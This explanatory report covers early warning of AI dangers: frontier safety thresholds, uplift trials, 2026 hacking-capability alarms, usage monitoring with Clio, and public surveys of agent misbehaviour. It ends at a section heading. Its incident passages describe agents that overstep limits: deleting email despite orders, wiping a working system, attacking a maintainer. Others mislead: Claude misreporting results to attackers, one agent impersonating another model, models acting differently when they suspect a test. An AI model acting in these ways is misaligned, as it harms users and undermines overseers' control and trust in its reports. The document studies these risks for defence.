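An incident database can record a new kind of threat only after something has happened. AI companies and governments also look for danger earlier, by testing what a model can do before its release. In a capability test, or evaluation, the model attempts tasks that resemble parts of a serious attack, such as breaking into a mock network. A high score is a warning sign even if nobody has misused the model.

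### From a test score to an alarm

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2024), introduced "early warning evaluations" and planned to run them often enough to learn that a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability before it got there. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, is the current version of its rules.

Google's staff start with a route to severe harm, such as a major cyberattack carried out with a model's help. They work out the minimum abilities a model would need for that route, which they call a Critical Capability Level. They then test for those abilities, giving the model tools and extra computing time because an attacker might do the same. Finally, they set an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, so that a model that crosses it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The threshold can reflect expert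 judgement as well as test scores.

When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually includes better protection for the model's weights and added safeguards against misuse. If they decide that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but staff can also get used to alerts and keep moving the threshold, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

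In spring 2025, Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and said it was speeding up work on safeguards.

Under its 2024 rules, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. The current rules require a full assessment before a model's first release outside Google, with lighter checks after later rounds of training. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk to the public that safeguards have not reduced. It makes no such promise for models that reach only the alert threshold, so people outside the company may never learn of the earliest warning.

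### How far below the danger to set the alarm

A model may improve before anyone tests it again, and a test may understate what it can do. A simple rule allows for both:

alarm level = dangerous level − most a model could gain before the next test − amount by which the test may understate ability

In an invented example, a hacking test is scored from 0 to 100, and a model with a true ability of 80 is dangerous. The developer tests every three months, models gain at most 5 points a month, and a score may be up to 10 points too low. The alarm level is therefore 80 − 15 − 10, or 55.

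A model that scores 54 does not set off the alarm, although its true ability could be 64. At 5 points a month, its true ability could reach 79 three months later, when it would score at least 69 and set off the alarm. The rule would have worked, but the model could be one point from danger, leaving about six days. A developer that needs two months to prepare safeguards must therefore set the alarm another 10 points lower.

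| Situation | Possible gain | Possible understatement | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| Test every three months, two months to prepare | 25 | 10 | 45 |
| Test every six months, no time to prepare | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Test every three months, two months to prepare, progress twice as fast | 50 | 10 | 20 |

If today's best model scores 50, only the first of these alarms has not gone off. Once ordinary models score above an alarm's level, that alarm no longer distinguishes between them. The developer then has to test more often, build a more accurate test, or add safeguards without waiting for a warning.

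It is hard to estimate how much capabilities will grow between tests, because past progress may be a poor guide to the next model. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. Tests may also understate what a model can do, by an uncertain amount, because an attacker may work harder than the testers to get dangerous help from it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

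### How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set their limits

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of these companies describe dangerous levels of capability and check test results against them. In their policies, three leading developers differ in how much they decide in advance.

| | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
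|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Earlier warning level | Alert thresholds below critical levels | "High", below "Critical" | A lower threshold for known weapons than for novel ones |
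| Main response | Response plan, then a review before release | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Published argument about the risk and the safeguards |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing such harm significantly more dangerous, while one at the Critical level could introduce a new way with no ready precedent. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. However, the company decides what is adequate and can end the halt by writing the standards, which weakens the promise.

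Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on fixed tests. The company says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a report every three to six months in which it argues from all the evidence. It also analyses a model separately when it releases one significantly more capable than those already covered, and it does the same within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy as current in December.

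One of Anthropic's thresholds does include a number. It covers AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the rate of progress. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic will act if it either expects or observes such a doubling, which matters because a doubling already visible in the results would be a late sign.

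Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it does test its models' hacking skills. Google and OpenAI both have one.

A written argument can include evidence that a fixed score would leave out, such as how a model behaves in everyday work, but it is also easier to adjust when the conclusion is inconvenient. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also argues that honesty about a company's constraints is better than promises the company won't keep. That is fair, but a government or hospital waiting for a warning would still have to trust the company's own account of its models.

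### Two trials of AI help with biology

A model that answers exam questions about viruses may still be little help to someone trying to grow one. Researchers can test this directly by comparing people who have access to a model with people who do not.

OpenAI presented one such trial as a step towards an early-warning system. In *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), Patwardhan and colleagues asked 100 people questions about creating a biological threat. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly chose who in each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet.

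Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, on a 10-point scale, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. OpenAI acknowledged that the result for total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. The correction reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss, so someone running a warning system might reasonably choose a less strict correction.

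*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work, which written answers cannot show. The study gave 153 people with little experience access to a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants got safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials they needed.

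The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain that difference. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

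This result is only partly reassuring. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely for those people and models, but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

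The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which are real obstacles for an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, was one of its two funders, though Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

Such trials are too slow to give early warning. GPT-5 came out during this one, and the results appeared almost six months after the last session, when developers had already released stronger models. The trials are more useful for calibrating quicker tests. This one suggests that high scores on biology questions overstated how much mid-2025 models could help a beginner in the laboratory. The same scores might understate how much a later model would help, or how much an expert would benefit.

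### The jump in hacking ability in 2026

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a model can carry out the whole task on a computer. It also set off the most serious alarms in 2026.

In late June, the US government restricted the release of new models because of their hacking abilities. According to articles collected by the OECD monitor, the government had first blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and then allowed access for some US companies, including trusted cybersecurity organisations. OpenAI briefed the government on its GPT-5.6 models and at first released them only to US customers whom officials had approved.

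OpenAI had rated the strongest of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical for cyberattack capability. The company's rules allowed it to release a High-rated model with safeguards, so the government in effect applied a lower threshold for restricting release than OpenAI did. It is unclear how much officials relied on test results. The restrictions gave approved organisations a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers could use the same models. But that advantage would last only until another developer, perhaps one that publishes its models' weights, reached a similar level of capability. An opinion article in the Washington Post called the policy "a misreading of AI threats".

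Six weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI gave a stronger warning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

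The decision followed a few days of tests and was announced the next morning. OpenAI acted because it could no longer rule out that Astra was dangerous, without waiting for proof that it was. This rule produces more false alarms, but it is a good one when waiting could cause serious harm.

After this alarm, OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. These measures were a response to both the tests and the Hugging Face break-in in July.

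OpenAI continued some of Astra's training under the new controls. On 1 September, 25 days after the alarm, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet that threshold.

### Whether tests can catch a sudden jump

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for dangerous capabilities would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

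This is a serious doubt because a model's ability could jump by more than the alarm's margin allows. In the invented example, a model that scored 54 could have a true ability of 64. If it then gained 30 points before the next test, instead of the expected maximum of 15, it would reach 94 without having set off the alarm. The developer can't choose a safe margin without knowing how large a jump is possible. Anthropic lists sudden changes as models grow among the limitations of its risk report.

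A test does not have to predict a jump in capability if the developer always tests a model before releasing it. Astra's tests found a large increase in hacking ability while the model was still inside the company. Testing more often during training also shortens the time in which a jump can go unnoticed. In the example, monthly tests would cut the expected gain between tests from 15 points to 5.

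This reply is strongest for misuse, since outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot yet access. It is weaker for AI agents that exceed their limits, because that danger begins when staff first give the model tools. In 2026, several break-ins happened during testing. The reply also depends on the test measuring the right thing, which is easier to check for hacking than for biology. Mowshowitz is therefore probably right about advance notice, but a company may still have time to act if it finds the jump before release and is willing to delay.

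### What governments could measure

A company's tests cover its own models, and the company decides which results to publish. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should themselves measure the abilities and effects of AI systems. Laws change much more slowly than AI does, and officials who depend on others for information may learn of a danger too late. Regular measurement could alert them to harmful systems already in use and to new abilities of strategic importance. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects.

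Their approach would also help set alarms. To estimate how much a model's capabilities could improve before the next test, an analyst needs results from many models on the same tests over several years. No single company has these results for its competitors' unreleased models.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does some of this testing. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, has tested American models as well as publicly downloadable ones from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both institutes have depended on companies' cooperation for access to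 unreleased models.

When a test finds a dangerous capability, the result still has to reach people who can act on it. Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed a system for this in 2024, borrowing from coordinated disclosure. People who find such capabilities, including company staff, government testers and independent researchers, would report them to a coordinating office. The office would alert defenders, who could restrict access to a model or prepare countermeasures. For each type of threat, one agency would lead a working group of officials, companies and outside experts. The Department of Energy, for example, would lead on nuclear weapons. The most serious threats would go to the president.

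Three-quarters of the coordinating office's $8 million budget would go on staff:

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 15 staff at $400,000 each | $6 million |
| Technology and infrastructure | $1.5 million |
| Communications and outreach | $300,000 |
| Training | $200,000 |

The budget works out at $8,000 to $80,000 per report for the expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year. With 1,000 reports, each staff member would handle about 67 a year, or more than one a week. That seems manageable for reports on capabilities, most of which would come from five to ten companies at first. The budget excludes the defenders' work, which would probably cost far more.

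Companies, the two government institutes and independent groups such as METR now serve as finders, but a coordinator is still largely missing. When Kraprayoon and colleagues wrote, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was receiving some reports from companies under a 2023 executive order, but it lacked the mandate and resources to coordinate a response. They warned that a new administration might remove the reporting requirement, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. With the June 2026 restrictions, the US government acted on a warning about a dangerous capability, but it did not create a permanent office that any finder could report to.

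In August 2026, Jen Easterly, who led the cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a federal AI risks council that would meet every week (*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Oman Observer, 2026). Technical leaders from the AI companies would join intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models. They would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind these signs is and what to do if it were true.

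Each week the council would send a classified assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more tests or call an emergency response. Easterly argues that this would need no new agency or law. Naming one person who must decide is the strongest part of the idea. The FAA had plenty of information about close calls near Washington before the 2025 collision, but nobody there put it together and acted on it.

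Most of the council's stories about possible threats would be wrong, since people can connect almost any set of weak signs into a plausible threat. Officials might stop listening after a few months of false alarms. The council would need to record its predictions and check how many came true. Classified assessments would also do little for a hospital or a small software project unless somebody turned them into advice that outsiders could read.

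### Abilities nobody thought to test for

A capability test finds only abilities that someone thought to test for. Google bases its critical levels on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if, among other conditions, its staff can describe how the danger would lead to severe harm and can measure the ability behind it. These criteria are a sensible way to use limited time, but they exclude threats that nobody has described. OpenAI also lists dangers that need more research, such as models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, but that list is likewise limited to dangers someone has thought of.

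*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies had concentrated on the same few familiar dangers, so most of them could miss the same new threat. The scores measure only written commitments, so a company may do more in practice, and some of the policies have changed since.

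Codebreaking may be an example. According to The Record, an internal Claude model found a new attack on a type of encryption, and Anthropic published the attack in November 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes an extension of the company's safeguards to new or improved ways of breaking widely used encryption. None of the thresholds in the three companies' frameworks mentions encryption. Google's and OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks are broad enough to include codebreaking, but a tester working from the list would have had no particular reason to look for it.

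Testing the right ability can still miss the conditions that make it dangerous, as Anthropic's hacking tests did before the 2026 break-ins.

Open-ended testing, in which skilled people explore a model without a checklist, is the most direct way to look for unknown dangers. It would help if some testers came from outside computer security and biology, because a banker or an electrical engineer might try things that a hacker or a virologist would not. Companies can also repeat old tests and invent new ones when a model's general ability improves greatly, even if it is below the threshold for every known danger. Google already uses scores on general tests to help decide when a model needs another full assessment.

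Open-ended testing has no natural stopping point, and a tester who finds nothing cannot tell how much remains unexplored. A few dozen experts working for several weeks will also try far fewer things than millions of users do in the first days after a release.

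## Monitoring how AI is used: company logs and public evidence

Once a model is in use, the company hosting it can check conversation logs for signs of danger, and outsiders can search what users post about their experiences. Both methods can detect a threat that no test covers, though usually only after it has appeared in real use.

### What a company can see

Everything people send to a hosted model, and everything it sends back, passes through the company's computers. The company also knows which account sent each request and when, so it can link conversations that look harmless individually. It cannot see what people do with the answers or what they ask a competitor's model. Anthropic also leaves some customers out of its analysis, including trusted organisations with "zero retention" agreements, under which it does not keep their conversations.

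Staff could not read millions of messages a day, so companies use classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise particular kinds of content, such as requests for help with fraud. A classifier can block an individual message immediately and can often recognise a familiar request in new words. But it is designed to detect only the kinds of harm its developers anticipated.

### How Clio groups conversations

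Anthropic built Clio to find uses of its models that nobody had listed. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it turns a large sample of conversations into a map that analysts can explore:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. A request for help with a nurse's job application might become "write a cover letter".
2. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups with a method called k-means. This places a centre for each group, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
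3. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any group whose description still reveals something private.
5. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories. Analysts browse them on a map, which they can colour by language, growth rate or how often the model refused.

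A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at the same rate a million would cost less than $500.

In one case, Clio grouped together a large number of conversations in which users of many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged them one by one would have had nothing to flag. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Clio groups conversations by what people are doing, so nobody had to describe this kind of abuse beforehand, though an analyst still had to notice the group's odd title among thousands of others.

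Grouping conversations works poorly for finding rare events. K-means puts every conversation into a group, so a single request for help with a terrible crime may end up among harmless requests that resemble it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### How well Clio worked

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that its overall picture of use is accurate, but the test did not measure whether an analyst would spot a small, unfamiliar danger. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on extracting private information from such summaries, treats their privacy as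 an open question.

Protecting privacy can also delay a warning. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. Suppose a new kind of misuse appears in 10 conversations in its first week, and the number doubles every week. A weekly run on all conversations would first show it in week four, when there were 80. A run on a tenth of them would not show it until week seven, when there were 640.

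When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check so that staff can trace and ban accounts. The privacy audit therefore does not cover these runs, which rely on strict limits on who may see the results. Anthropic does not automatically ban users for appearing in a Clio group, since some of them may be harmless.

Anthropic used Clio in this way before the 2024 US elections and after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer. In both cases, staff first had Claude pick out the relevant conversations, so they were looking for unknown dangers within an area they already considered risky. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which the company's rules forbid.

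Clio also exposed mistakes by the classifiers. Some had flagged job applications, and others the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers were checked against another model's judgement, which may be wrong, so the comparison is better for finding likely errors than for counting them.

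In November 2025, Anthropic was still using Clio to measure how people used Claude. Anthropic combines automated safeguards with human investigators to catch attackers. It reports that these led it to ban 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It has since updated its classifiers and widened its use of probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity as it runs.

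### A spying campaign in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

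Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers went unnoticed long enough to start the campaign. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities, appears to have told Congress in December that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, but the printed transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), garbles his sentence.

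Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", worked with the authorities, and gave technical information to industry partners. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it. The warning came too late to prevent the successful break-ins but may have limited the damage, and the bans stopped those accounts from attacking anyone else.

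The logs included Claude's reports to the attackers, which were not always true. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Investigators therefore had to check which break-ins had happened. Anthropic's announcement of the case also wrongly gave the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second". The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

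Two weeks is fast compared with the SolarWinds hackers' 14 months or more, but it would be too slow for some later attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a breach in which criminals went from first access to bulk data theft in only hours. It also reports that the methods used in the 2025 campaign have spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. The 2025 report was thus an accurate early warning of this trend, and defenders who read it had months to prepare.

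### Influence operations that left office paperwork

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) shows that the most revealing evidence can differ between cases. OpenAI had banned accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

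The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to produce propaganda. Huo writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that those reports revealed details of campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

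The operators also appeared to control a research centre whose local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. Antoniuk (2026) adds in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be those employees' own research. A detector for AI-written propaganda would therefore have flagged little of it.

People who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate their success, so OpenAI could not simply trust the operators' claims. Outsiders can at least check whether a newspaper published a given story. OpenAI shared information on both campaigns with the authorities. One episode in the Russian operators' reports dates from May 2026, about five months before the public heard of it.

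Neither company could see a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. Two companies could each hold half the evidence and find nothing alarming, as the airline and the Army did before the Washington collision.

### Searching public posts for AI that defies its users

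People outside the companies cannot read the logs, but users often post screenshots when an AI system does something alarming. In April 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Scheming in the wild*, a study of such posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The study defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what a system's developers or users intend, but it also counts related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

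The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a shared conversation, and used words associated either with scheming or with shock and fear. Searching for people's reactions can catch behaviour that nobody has named, much as disease surveillance can catch unnamed diseases by searching for "mystery" illnesses. A cheap language model then removed clearly irrelevant posts, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers instructed it to be conservative and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.

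| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts with a score of 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an agent that was asked to start a different AI model failed to do so and pretended to be that model for seven hours. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to a widely used software project. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. No incident scored 9, and 516 of the 698 scored 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubts about credibility.

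Two experts rated 52 posts to check Claude's scoring. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their combined verdict was 0.77. But the researchers had chosen those posts to include many real examples, which were very rare in the full collection. If Claude wrongly scored one in 400 of the screened posts at 5 or more, about half of the 895 would be false alarms.

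Screenshots can also be fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood rather than schemed. The study acknowledges that poor understanding could explain the most damaging cases, including one in which an agent deleted two and a half years of students' work. Whether an agent schemed or misunderstood matters less for preventing such losses than for studying scheming, because either kind of agent needs tighter limits on what it can delete.

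The study also found behaviour researchers had not been looking for. Some models wrongly concluded that a real conversation was a test and changed their answers. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed the break-ins in which Claude made a closely related mistake, although in that case its instructions had told it that it was in a simulation.

### Behaviour, use or attention

The number of incidents rose almost fivefold between the first and last months, much faster than two measures of how much people were posting.

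| | 12 October–12 November 2025 | 9 February–12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the rise in incidents, but that leaves three others:

incidents found = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents that users post with good evidence

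Suppose that use of AI agents doubled over the period and that users became 1.5 times as likely to post good evidence. Together these changes would triple the count, and the rest of the observed rise would mean that incidents per use had increased by a factor of about 1.6. If use had tripled instead, the two changes would explain a 4.5-fold rise, and the agents' behaviour would hardly have changed.

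The comparison figures make it less likely that general interest in AI explains the whole rise. They do not rule out a change in what people post, such as programmers learning to attach a screenshot when an agent misbehaves, and they do not measure use. Several new agents came out during those months, including the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, and an agent that can delete files can cause incidents in more ways than a chatbot can. Growing use of agents could therefore account for much of the rise. The study does not claim to have separated these causes.

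AI companies could help settle the question by publishing how many tasks their agents perform. Until they do, the count is more useful for noticing a sudden change than for judging whether models are getting worse. The count is also almost certainly too low, because many people never post and employees often can't share what happens at work.

### Other traces that outsiders can follow

Open-source intelligence, the use of publicly available information to investigate something, can draw on more than social media. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons monitoring about how to detect an AI system operating outside human control. Their June paper, *Signals in the Noise*, lists 12 traces that such a system might leave and rates each one. The table shows five.

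| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Users' posts of conversations in which AI misbehaves | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies of the system on other computers | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
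| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easily imitated |

The experts had the most confidence in network traffic. Advanced models need so much computing power that most run in the data centres of a few companies. An agent that depends on one of those models has to contact it for every step of its reasoning, so a rogue agent could hide its purpose more easily than it could avoid contacting the model.

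Bollinger and colleagues argue that outsiders can monitor this traffic without special access. That seems too optimistic, because they also explain that the organisations that can see it are cloud providers, which are not the ones now watching for AI risks. Elsewhere they are more cautious. They call open-source intelligence "complementary, not primary" and say it cannot on its own detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed loss of control, because there has not been one.

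Their strongest argument for outside monitoring is that testing a model can miss risks that appear when an organisation uses it. In December 2025, an Amazon programming agent that had been given a routine repair deleted a working system in order to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. An evaluation of the model alone could easily have missed this danger, because it depended on what the agent had permission to change.

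### Tracking the tools that agents use

An AI agent can do only what its tools allow, such as move a meeting with a calendar tool or send money with a payment tool. Developers often publish these tools for others to download, so outsiders can see which abilities agents are about to gain. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tracked 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

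All the tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Stein searched two public collections and used a language model to remove entries that were not working tools. The model then sorted the tools by whether they read information, help an agent reason, or change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

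Tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Most supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions, which can carry higher stakes, were also growing fast. Stein tried out this kind of monitoring with the UK's financial authorities, who could use it to prepare before agents that trade or move money become common.

Calendar tools show how much lead time watching public tool sites can give. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on one such site in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made version to its chatbot the following April, and OpenAI did the same in August. Someone watching the site would have had four to eight months' notice that AI assistants might soon be able to change ordinary users' appointments. This is a single example picked with hindsight, and many published tools never become popular.

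Stein had download figures for only about a quarter of the tools. A download shows that somebody installed a tool, perhaps only to try it, and the figures leave out the ready-made connections in popular chatbots. Criminals can keep their own tools private. Agents may increasingly write their own tools as they need them, which would leave fewer for outsiders to count. By February 2026, AI had visibly helped create 62% of new tool packages, up from 6% in January 2025.

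Like Clio, the study grouped tools by similarity without choosing topics beforehand. About a quarter of the tools fitted no group. An analyst looking for unfamiliar uses might do well to start with those, although many will be ungrouped only because they are badly described.

### What companies choose to publish

Companies decide which discoveries to make public, except where the law requires disclosure. Tamkin and colleagues admit that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, because rivals could use it to learn about a company's customers. A report of serious misuse can also embarrass a company, or serve as publicity for how well it catches criminals.

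Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, and are not typical. They help defenders learn what is newly possible, but nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them. The report covers activity that Anthropic stopped as early as December 2025, so some cases may have gone unpublished for nine months. The company shared intelligence with authorities and partners "where appropriate", but a small business that was not a partner would have had to wait for the report.

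More openness would also create risks. A detailed account of how a company detected an attack could help the next attacker avoid detection, and conversations contain secrets that users never agreed to share. A company could reduce both problems by regularly publishing totals, such as the number of accounts it investigated and banned for each kind of misuse, along with the total usage of its models. Outsiders could then follow trends without reading anyone's conversations.

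### Models that leave no central log

This company monitoring does not work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. The developer does not receive their requests, so it cannot group their conversations, and it has no accounts to ban. Companies that host open-weight models could keep logs, but each sees only its own customers. An attacker banned by Anthropic or OpenAI can switch to an open-weight model, where neither company can see what the attacker does. A fall in the misuse these companies detect could therefore mean that attackers have given up or that they have switched models.

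Outside monitoring covers part of the gap, because users of open-weight models also post about strange behaviour and their agents can use the same public tools that Stein counted. But criminals have no reason to post about successful attacks. Bollinger and colleagues warn that outsiders will see less as more agents run entirely on local machines and no longer need to contact a cloud provider. The first sign of an attack using an open-weight model would probably appear on the victim's network, where an intrusion detector or a decoy could catch it without anyone knowing which model the attacker had used.

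## Legal duties to report AI incidents, and the incidents of 2026

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report some incidents to an authority. Only some of these duties had taken effect by December 2026, and that year's incidents involving AI agents were their first serious test.

### What each law requires

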